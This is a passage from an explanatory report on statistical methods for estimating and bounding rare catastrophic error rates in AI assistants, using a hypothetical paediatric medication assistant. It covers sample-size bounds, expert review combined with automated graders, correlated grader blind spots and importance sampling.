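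Real models can be close to the second case. Kim and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In another, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when a recipe ratio contained exactly one cup of water, which the model tended to convert needlessly into teaspoons. The researchers counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out many random slips and makes the remaining failures look more concentrated. However, repeated sampling changed little in the radiology test described earlier.

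One answer per question isn't always enough. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 harmful requests and ran each request 20 times with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, the decision changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests, for example from refusal to full compliance. Even at a temperature of zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, though some of these changes came from the automated judge rather than the model. A tester who asks each question once can easily misjudge how a model handles a particular question. But when the aim is to estimate the average over all questions, a new question is always at least as informative as a repeat.

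Repeats can still be worthwhile if they take less time to check. An expert who has just looked up the paracetamol dose might need ten minutes for the first answer and two minutes for each further answer to the same question, so ten answers would take 28 minutes. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 5.3 independent answers, at just over five minutes each, which is better than ten minutes for a new question. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only 1.8, at more than 15 minutes each. A developer can estimate ρ from a small pilot, but only if the pilot contains errors.

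Reports that mix up prompts and responses are hard to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response in four of 328 cases. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users see individual responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, between 0.24% and 1.2% of the sampled responses were harmful.

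### How far a clean test should change a belief

A sample that is too small to prove anything can still be some evidence. Kaur measures how much by comparing two possibilities, for example that a model's harm rate is *p* or that it is half of that. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result at the higher rate, divided by its chance at the lower one. For a clean sample it is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

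Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose someone thinks the medication assistant is equally likely to have an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. After 1,000 clean answers the ratio is 0.95, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49%. After 30,000 clean answers the ratio is 0.22, and the probability falls to 18%.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe assistant is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the assistant is safe start out even, the test must raise them to 100 to 1. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean answers when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

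By the same method, one observed failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence for these pairs of rates when *p* is about 0.69/*n*, or about 1 in 750 for a test with 520 prompts. When *p* is smaller, a single failure is stronger evidence because it nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result changes little because testers expect no failures at either rate. When *p* is larger, a clean result is stronger evidence.

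For a test of 1,000 answers, the crossing point is about 1 in 1,440, and the medication assistant's rate is well below it. One catastrophic answer would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 66%, while a clean result would lower it by only one percentage point. For a test of 30,000 answers, the crossing point is about 1 in 43,000, and the assistant's rate is above it. A single catastrophic answer would then lower the probability of the higher rate to 31%, because the experts would expect three errors at the higher rate and one and a half at the lower one, and finding only one fits the lower rate better.

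The developer should still correct that answer. The calculation only compares how plausible two rates are, not whether the assistant can recommend a lethal dose at all. One reproducible example shows that it can, which no number of clean answers could rule out.

### What existing test suites can show

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used safety test suites. The suites have 250 to 2,100 items each, mostly requests that a model should refuse. For seven of the eight, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers, so a clean result is meaningful evidence of a lower rate. At 1 in 1,000, a model would pass AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, 59% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would pass AdvBench 95% of the time and the largest suite 81% of the time.

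The suites work less well for comparing models. Even when the old model's harm rate is 1 in 100, the chance of detecting that a new model has halved it ranges from 15% to 59%. Detecting that change 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement.

These results depend only on the size of each suite and on assumed harm rates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. They also overstate how useful some suites are for detecting harmful answers. One suite measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a perfect score on either would not show how often a model gives harmful answers.

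The prompts in a suite may also differ from what people ask. Kaur compared two of the suites with 9,089 real user messages and found that prompts within the suites resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The rule of three gives a bound only for the kind of question the testers sampled. If 30,000 textbook questions about common drugs produce no errors, the bound of 1 in 10,000 applies only to such questions, and the rate could be much higher for parents typing at three in the morning.

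Many developers don't publish enough data to calculate a bound. In nine public safety documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

A clean result from at most 100,000 independent trials cannot shift the odds by a factor of two if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging test suites for such rare harms and rely on other evidence. However, the limit of 100,000 is a judgement about budgets, and it applies to passively sampled questions.

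Testers who look for failures can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose a team of pharmacists spends a day trying to get a lethal recommendation, and would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous assistant but only 10% of the time with an acceptable one. If the team fails, the odds that the assistant is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much between an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. But the whole day counts as one trial, however many questions the team asks, because each question builds on the last. The developer also has to know both success rates, and measuring the rate for dangerous assistants requires an assistant already known to be dangerous. If the team would succeed just as often against acceptable assistants, its failure is no evidence of safety.

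### Drugs, aircraft and cars

Other industries have the same problem with rare harm, and none has solved it by pre-release testing alone. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives about 1,500 as the number of people expected to take a new drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before approval. If none of them has a particular reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 500 on its rate. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients has only a 14% chance of appearing among them. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

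The agency's later guidance, *Premarketing Risk Assessment*, states that no database collected before approval can be large enough to detect every safety problem, so regulators continue to monitor drugs after approval. Trials also have an advantage over ratings of written advice, because doctors follow the participants for months and can see whether they are injured.

The rule of three can also overstate a risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it to assign a frequency to some reactions that did not appear in the trials but that patients reported after approval. The result can be higher than the true frequency because the bound reflects the size of the trials. Similarly, a bound of 1 in 10,000 is not evidence that an assistant makes 100 catastrophic errors a week.

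Aircraft software has much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would run for an average of 114 years before one of them failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if nothing else is known about a program, a period without failures gives only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of them.

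Computers later became fast enough to simulate very long tests. But as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, people then doubt whether the test can be trusted, including the program that decides whether each output is correct. AI advice has much the same problem. A developer can easily generate a million answers and have an automated grader score them all, but the result is only as reliable as the grader. Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on how much testing a developer can do and what else is known about the system.

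The history of driverless cars shows how such a limit can change. In 2016 the US research organisation RAND calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. That distance again follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate. Showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so test-driving alone could not provide the evidence before release.

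Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo had data through June 2026 on more than 270 million miles without a human driver. It reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo and more than 1,000 expected for human drivers, enough for a precise comparison. But at the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, too few to compare death rates precisely.

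The cars drove most of these miles carrying passengers, after the company had decided that they were safe enough to release. An AI developer can also collect far more data after release than before. But a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a report, while a parent who gives a child the wrong dose may never tell the developer.

### Whether earlier evidence can reduce the sample

All these calculations ignore any evidence about the assistant from before the test. Bayesian methods use that evidence to set a prior, which gives a probability for each possible error rate, and then update it as results come in. A favourable prior can greatly reduce the number of answers that must be checked.

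Suppose the developer has corrected the cause of the assistant's catastrophic errors and is 90% sure that the correction worked. If it worked, the error rate is now practically zero. If it failed, the rate is still 1 in 10,000. After about 7,500 clean answers, the probability that the correction failed drops from 10% to 5%. A developer who was only 50% sure at the start that the correction worked would need about 29,000 clean answers to reach 5%, or about four times as many.

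But this reduction in checking depends on the 90% figure. If the evidence for the correction justified only 50%, the probability that it had failed would still be 32% after 7,500 clean answers. The example also assumes that a failed correction leaves the error rate at 1 in 10,000. If a failed correction might instead have reduced the rate to 1 in 100,000, 7,500 clean answers would hardly help to distinguish failure from success.

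Results from an earlier version of the assistant can also serve as a prior. If experts found no errors in 20,000 of its answers, and the new version has the same error rate, the developer needs 10,000 more clean answers to bound the error rate at 1 in 10,000. If the developer counts each old answer as half an answer, because the versions differ, it needs 20,000 more. There is no standard way to choose this discount. Retraining a model to correct one error can introduce another, and a new error that affects only a few questions would not show up in the old results and probably not in the new sample.

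Littlewood and Strigini examined how strong a prior must be when the reliability target is far beyond what testing can show. In their example, an engineer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins. Even a good track record gives limited assurance. If a company's last ten products all met their safety targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves a risk of about 8% that it won't.

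The strongest priors come from knowing how a system works. Suppose a short conventional program checks every paracetamol dose the medication assistant proposes against the child's weight and blocks any dose above the safe maximum. Engineers can check this program much more thoroughly than a language model, so they have good reason to assume that tenfold paracetamol doses will be extremely rare as long as the program reads the weight and dose correctly. The experts can then spend their hours on dangers they have less reason to be confident about, such as drug interactions.

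## Combining automated screening with expert review

When an AI gives a million answers a week, experts cannot read them all, so a developer can have an automated grader score every answer and use the scores to choose which ones experts review. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, in which a cheap, imperfect measurement of every item is followed by an expensive, accurate measurement of a sample. It finds most catastrophic errors with far fewer expert reviews than random sampling, but the errors the grader misses are even harder to find than they would be with random sampling.

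### From grader scores to an error rate

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In one week the medication assistant gives 100 catastrophic answers and 999,900 others. The grader flags 90 of the catastrophic answers and 9,999 of the others, or 10,089 in all. The flagged and unflagged answers form two strata, groups that do not overlap and together contain every answer.

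| Stratum | Answers | Catastrophic answers | Share that are catastrophic | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,089 | 90 | 1 in 112 | 335 |
| Unflagged | 989,911 | 10 | 1 in 99,000 | 300,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

At ten minutes per answer, experts need about 56 hours to see a catastrophic error among the flagged answers, compared with 5,000 hours in a random sample. Reading every flagged answer takes about 1,700 hours and finds all 90 errors among them if the experts overlook none. Seeing one of the ten errors that were not flagged takes roughly 300,000 reviews. This falls to about 256,000 if all the answers reviewed come from the same week, because experts never read the same answer twice.

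To estimate the overall error rate, experts read a random sample from each stratum, at rates the developer sets in advance. Each catastrophic answer they find is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If experts read one in ten flagged answers, each error they find there counts as ten. If they read one in 100 unflagged answers, each error there counts as 100. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of answers gives the estimate, which can also be written as:

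estimated error rate = Σ (*N*_h / *N*) × (*x*_h / *n*_h)

*N* is the total number of answers, and *N*_h is the number in stratum *h*. Experts read *n*_h answers from that stratum and find *x*_h errors.

Kim (2026) explains in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that this estimate is right on average, no matter how poor the grader is, because the developer chose the selection probabilities and therefore knows them exactly. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise. But every answer must have some chance of selection. If experts read only flagged answers, no weighting can account for errors in the unflagged ones.

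The variance of the estimate, the square of its standard error, is:

variance = Σ (*N*_h / *N*)² × (1 − *n*_h / *N*_h) × *p*_h(1 − *p*_h) / *n*_h

where *p*_h is the error rate within the stratum. If every review costs the same, the variance is smallest when the number of reviews in each stratum is proportional to *N*_h × √(*p*_h(1 − *p*_h)), a rule called Neyman allocation. The developer does not know *p*_h beforehand and has to guess it from a pilot or from earlier weeks.

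With 10,000 reviews, the rule assigns about 2,300 to flagged answers and 7,700 to unflagged ones. The standard error is then about 40 catastrophic answers a week, compared with 100 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 60,000 reviews to be as precise.

However, the standard error does not show how much the estimate depends on a single error. There is a 93% chance that the 7,700 unflagged answers include no catastrophic error, and the estimate is then usually near 90. If they include one, it counts as 129, and the estimate rises to about 220. Developers can avoid being misled by either result if they report the two strata separately, with an upper confidence bound for the unflagged answers.

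### What a clean sample of unflagged answers can rule out

Suppose experts read all 10,089 answers flagged in a week and confirm 90 catastrophic errors, then find none in a sample of 10,000 unflagged answers. By the rule of three, the full set of unflagged answers could still contain up to 297 catastrophic errors, so the week's total could be as high as 387.

To show that there are fewer than 200 errors in total, or 2 in 10,000 answers, experts would have to find no errors in about 27,000 unflagged answers. Including the flagged answers, they would review about 37,000 and have a 76% chance of success. Random sampling needed about 97,000 reviews for a similar chance. Screening therefore cuts the number of reviews needed to rule out a higher rate by about 60%, compared with about 99% for finding a first error.

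A more sensitive grader leaves fewer errors behind. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the exact relationship when experts review every flagged answer:

error rate among unreviewed answers = overall error rate × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − share reviewed)

Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 95% halves the number of missed errors, from ten to five. Developers can often raise sensitivity by lowering the score at which the grader flags an answer, but this also produces more false alarms. If a lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the grader would flag about 50,000 answers. Experts would spend five times as long reading flagged answers to find seven more errors than at 90% sensitivity.

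Experts can also miss errors in the answers they read, even in flagged answers, of which only 1 in 112 is catastrophic. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 conversations with a food-ordering chatbot for defects. They disagreed about eight, and in seven of those one person had missed a real defect.

### Stratifying by topic

Developers can also divide answers by topic, for example into dosing, pregnancy, children, drug interactions and everything else. This helps most when the grader is worse at some topics than others.

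Suppose 20 of the week's 100 catastrophic errors concern drug interactions. The grader catches 12 of those and 78 of the other 80. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but eight of the ten errors it misses are about interactions. If interactions make up 5% of the assistant's answers, experts would have to review about 18,500 unflagged interaction answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a missed error, compared with 300,000 unflagged answers across all topics.

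The developer does not know where the missed errors are, so experts still have to read some answers from every stratum. Otherwise errors in a topic that everyone considers safe, such as vitamins, could go unnoticed indefinitely. Each answer also has to belong to exactly one stratum, so the developer needs a fixed rule for questions that fit two, such as one about a drug interaction in a pregnant woman. If the program sorts some answers into the wrong topic, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because the developer still knows each answer's chance of selection.

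Separate figures for each topic also show changes that an overall sensitivity hides. If people start asking twice as many questions about interactions, the grader's overall sensitivity falls even though its sensitivity on each topic stays the same.

### Why the number of flags is misleading

Tracking the number of flags is a poor substitute for expert review. In the example, the grader flags 1.0089% of answers, about 100 times the true error rate. If the assistant's catastrophic errors doubled to 200 a week, the number of flags would rise by only 89, to 10,178. Chance alone typically moves the weekly number by about 100.

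Automated graders also disagree with people when errors are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. In another case, applying a different criterion to the same 100 notes lowered the measured rate from 35.2% to 9.1%.

There is a standard correction, which epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated graders. Flags come from real errors that the grader catches and from sound answers that it wrongly flags:

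flag rate = sensitivity × error rate + false-positive rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the medication assistant, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or exactly 1 in 10,000. But the result depends on a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. If the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate rises to 12.2 in 10,000. At 1.1%, it falls to −10.2 in 10,000, which is impossible. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about 11 times the true rate.

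Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue that had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the grader's error rates. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. This avoids an impossible number, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that there were no errors.

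To estimate the error rate to within 20% using a grader, the developer would have to know the grader's false-positive rate to within about 0.0018 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take about 31 million answers that experts had confirmed to be free of catastrophic error, whereas reviewing 250,000 random answers would estimate the error rate equally well without a grader. Two-phase sampling does not require knowing the false-positive rate, because experts check the flagged answers.

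Reusing one measurement of the grader's error rates for several assistants is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between one grader's sensitivity and its false-positive rate was 38 percentage points on one model's answers but only 9 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better one is worse, as it did in this study. If a new version of the medication assistant writes in a style that raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, the old correction would falsely add more than 1,000 catastrophic answers to the weekly estimate.

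The correction fails if the grader flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In one batch of 100 conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, the chatbot's automated quality check flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 defects.

The underlying grader flagged a suspected defect in 125 of 220 conversations, but the quality check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed or broke a fixed rule. The grader also had no category for errors in the order or its confirmation, so it scored 113 of 114 such problems under "brand voice". A developer therefore has to test both whether the grader detects an error and whether the flag reaches an expert.

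### "Noisy but Valid"

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test that a system passes or fails. The developer chooses a maximum failure rate α and has people label a small set of answers, which gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*. If the true failure rate were exactly α, the grader would flag a share *f* + (*s* − *f*)α of all answers. The system passes only if the grader flags a smaller share on a much larger set, by at least this margin:

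margin = 1.645 × √[*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + α² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − α)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀]

Here *c* is the flag rate expected at the limit, *n* is the number of answers that only the grader scored, *m*₁ is the number of failures that people labelled, and *m*₀ is the number of acceptable answers they labelled. Fewer human labels widen the margin and make the test harder to pass. The 1.645 is meant to keep the chance of passing an unsafe system at about 5%.

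The method assumes that the human labels are correct, that both sets are independent samples of the same system's answers, and that the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are constant throughout. The developer must also choose the grader using separate data.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on toxic comments, hate speech and answers to potentially harmful requests. A typical simulation had a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. The method kept the rate of wrongful passes close to 5%. It passed safe systems more often than a test using only the human labels when the grader was good, but less often when the grader was poor. A version given the grader's true sensitivity and false-positive rate outperformed every practical method.

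One of their examples shows how a small set of labels can mislead. A classifier was wrong 41% of the time, above the 30% limit. On 25 human labels, the grader appeared to have a false-positive rate of 53%, yet it flagged only 45% of the large set. The test that combined the labels with the grader's flags wrongly passed the classifier, because the low flag rate counted as evidence of few failures. The test based on the 25 human labels alone did not pass it.

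Feng and colleagues also derive when the grader is worth using. With many labels, their test beats human labels alone only if:

(*s* − *f*)² > [α² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*R* + (1 − α)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *R*)] / [*R*(1 − *R*)]

where *R* is the true failure rate. For the medication assistant, with a limit of 2 in 10,000, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is about 99. The test would need about 125 times as many human labels as a test without a grader. To be worth using with a sensitivity of 90%, the grader would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 22,000, instead of 1 in 100.

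A set of 100 human labels would also have a 99% chance of containing no catastrophic answer, and without one the developer could not estimate the sensitivity. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare. The results are good evidence for using graders to test for common failures, but they do not apply to an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Several of the same researchers improved the method in a later paper, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). They estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, using the human labels to exclude implausible values. They also group answers by the grader's confidence and estimate its error rates separately in each group. This lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 30% compared with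 the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, but the method can be biased if it excludes the true values.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the grader's scores to adjust an estimate from a random sample of expert reviews:

estimate = expert error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate over all answers − flag rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain fewer flagged answers than usual, it probably contains fewer errors, so the formula raises the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Neither needs a separate estimate of the grader's false-positive rate.

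The reduction in expert ratings depends on how much of their variation the grader's scores explain. Kim calculates that if the scores explain 70% of it and the grader rates 2,000 answers, a study that would otherwise need 200 expert ratings needs only 65. In this case, having the grader rate more answers cannot reduce the number of expert ratings below 30% of the original.

For the medication assistant, the grader's flags explain only about 0.8% of the variation, because more than 99% of them are false alarms. The method would therefore reduce the number of random reviews needed to estimate the error rate from 250,000 to about 248,000. With λ set to 1, it would need about 100 times as many reviews as it would take without the grader, because each false alarm would count as much as a real error. The best λ is about 0.009, close to the share of flags that are real.

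The much larger savings from two-phase sampling come from reading flagged answers at a higher rate. Developers can combine this with prediction-powered inference by weighting each review by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Kim does. Varying the sampling rate only to account for differences in the grader's accuracy between strata saves little, at most 12.9% of human ratings in Kim's examples.

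### Active testing

Active testing chooses which answers to label by predicting where labels will be most informative. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to answer each question ten times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. This measure is used to sort the questions into five strata and to approximate Neyman allocation. On four question sets with known answers, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and reached the same precision with 22.9% fewer labels on average.

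An earlier approach gave each question its own selection probability and did no better than random sampling. When the smaller model was confident about a question that the larger one found hard, that question was unlikely to be selected, so it carried a very large weight if it was. A few such questions could dominate the estimate, much as one unflagged error counts as 129 in the medication example. Using strata reduces this problem, and Liu and colleagues also guarantee that every stratum gets some labels.

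*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduced the computation needed to choose questions and showed how to estimate during a test how accurate the result is likely to be. But these methods were developed for much more common errors. Even a 22.9% reduction in reviews would leave about 193,000 of the 250,000 needed for the medication assistant. Questions also look safe when the smaller model is confidently wrong about them, and the assistant may be confidently wrong about the same ones.

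### When the grader and the assistant share blind spots

A grader can catch most errors in a test and still miss the ones the assistant actually makes. If both models learned from text that rarely mentions the interaction between tranylcypromine and dextromethorphan, the assistant may approve the combination and the grader may fail to flag it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this is a particular risk when both models belong to the same family.

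Suppose the developer believes the grader's sensitivity is 90%, but it is only 50% for the assistant's own errors. In one week, experts confirm 90 catastrophic answers among those the grader flagged. Dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 a week, but the true total is 180, and 90 of them are unflagged. Experts would need to read about 33,000 randomly sampled unflagged answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those 90.

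Adding a second grader helps less than its own sensitivity suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If the graders miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of all errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

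Two graders that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, they would miss 6%.

That correlation is realistic for some tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In another group of ten weaker graders, the average correlation was 0.21, so their ten votes carried as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. These were not medical errors, so the correlation for missed drug interactions could be higher or lower.

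Choosing graders from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when both are accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

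Even a different kind of grader can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. A grader with different information may be more useful. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader flagged a faulty answer only when it was given the three source passages behind the answer. A medication grader could likewise look up every drug pair in an interaction database instead of relying on what it learned in training.

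Developers can compare the errors two graders catch to estimate how many both missed, but the estimate will be too low if the graders tend to miss the same errors. If their misses are independent, the number both miss is about the number only the first catches, times the number only the second catches, divided by the number both catch. Suppose each grader catches 90 of 100 errors. With independent misses, 81 errors are caught by both graders and nine by each alone, so the formula correctly gives one error missed by both. With a correlation of 0.56, 86 are caught by both and only four by each alone. The formula then gives 0.2, although both graders missed six.

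Some shared errors can be detected without expert labels. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. A developer could test medication graders similarly, by asking separately whether two drugs are safe together and whether they are unsafe together. But if both graders consistently classify a dangerous combination as safe, they will accept the first statement and reject the second, and the check will miss the error.

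Planted errors test the grader more directly, because the developer knows the right answer. If the grader catches 270 of 300 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to errors of that kind is roughly 86% to 93%. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used pairs of correct and faulty actions by AI agents working with medical records, with eight types of error. Graders needed to see what the record system had returned, because some errors did not show in the agent's final answer. Medical training did not necessarily make a grader better, but combining language models with fixed rules helped.

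The planted errors must not come only from models that share the grader's blind spots. In *When Rubrics Fail*, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna checked the planted errors, and the researchers spot-checked its reasoning. This check is efficient, but it may discard the errors that language models fail to recognise as dangerous, which would make the grader look more sensitive than it is. Pharmacists can reduce this bias by writing some of the planted errors and adding every catastrophic answer that experts find among the unflagged ones.

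## Estimating the chance of a dangerous answer to a given question

Some questions are so common that a developer needs to know the risk of each one. Suppose many parents ask the medication assistant how much ibuprofen to give a 12-kilogram child, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. The obvious way to measure this question-level risk is direct sampling, or asking the same question many times and counting the dangerous answers. Estimating the risk with a relative standard error of 13% would take about 560,000 answers. Importance sampling and splitting, two families of statistical methods, can sometimes reach the same precision with far fewer.

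They help only with errors that vary from one answer to the next, not with questions that the assistant always gets wrong.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling takes its answers from an altered copy of the model that makes dangerous errors more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model writes a particular answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model writes it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is dangerous and 0 if it is not. The question-level risk is the total probability of all dangerous answers:

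risk = Σ *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the total unchanged:

risk = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

This is an average over the altered model's answers, in which each dangerous answer counts as *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), its importance weight. A tester can therefore draw *n* answers from the altered model and calculate:

estimated risk = (1/*n*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

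A program computes *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the answer's tokens. The estimate is right on average, as long as the altered model can write every dangerous answer that the real one can. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies the same identity to random inputs, to estimate how often they lead to a particular rare output.

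Suppose the altered assistant gives a dangerous answer to the ibuprofen question 10% of the time, and the alteration makes every dangerous answer 1,000 times more likely. Each dangerous answer then has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 answers contains about 50 dangerous ones, so the estimated risk is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

In practice the weights differ. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into a part that comes from the scarcity of errors and a part that comes from uneven weights. Their result gives:

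relative standard error = √[(1 − *r* + *D*) / (*r* × *n*)]

Here *r* is the altered model's error rate, and *D* is the variance of the weights among its dangerous answers, divided by the square of their average. With equal weights, *D* is 0 and the relative standard error is √(0.9 / 50), or about 13%. If the standard deviation of the weights equals their average, *D* is 1 and the relative standard error rises to 19%. If *D* is 10, the relative standard error is 47%.

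Weights easily become uneven because each one is a product of probability ratios for every token in the answer. If the real model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability just 2% higher than the altered model does, the answer's weight is 1.02 to the power of 300, or about 380. A stronger alteration produces more errors to count but usually makes the weights more uneven.

### Errors the altered model seldom makes

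The estimate can be far too low if the alteration makes one kind of error common but leaves another rare. Suppose the real assistant tells parents to give ten times the correct dose of ibuprofen in 2 of every 100,000 answers. In another 8, it tells them to give the correct dose every hour. Together these make up the risk of 1 in 10,000. The altered assistant recommends the tenfold dose in 10% of its answers, but gives the hourly advice no more often than the real one.

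A sample of 500 answers from the altered assistant then has a 96% chance of containing no hourly advice. The tester sees about 50 tenfold doses, each with a weight of 0.0002, and estimates a risk of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true figure. In the other 4% of samples, the hourly advice usually appears once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 20 times the true risk. The estimates average out to the true risk, but almost every one is badly wrong.

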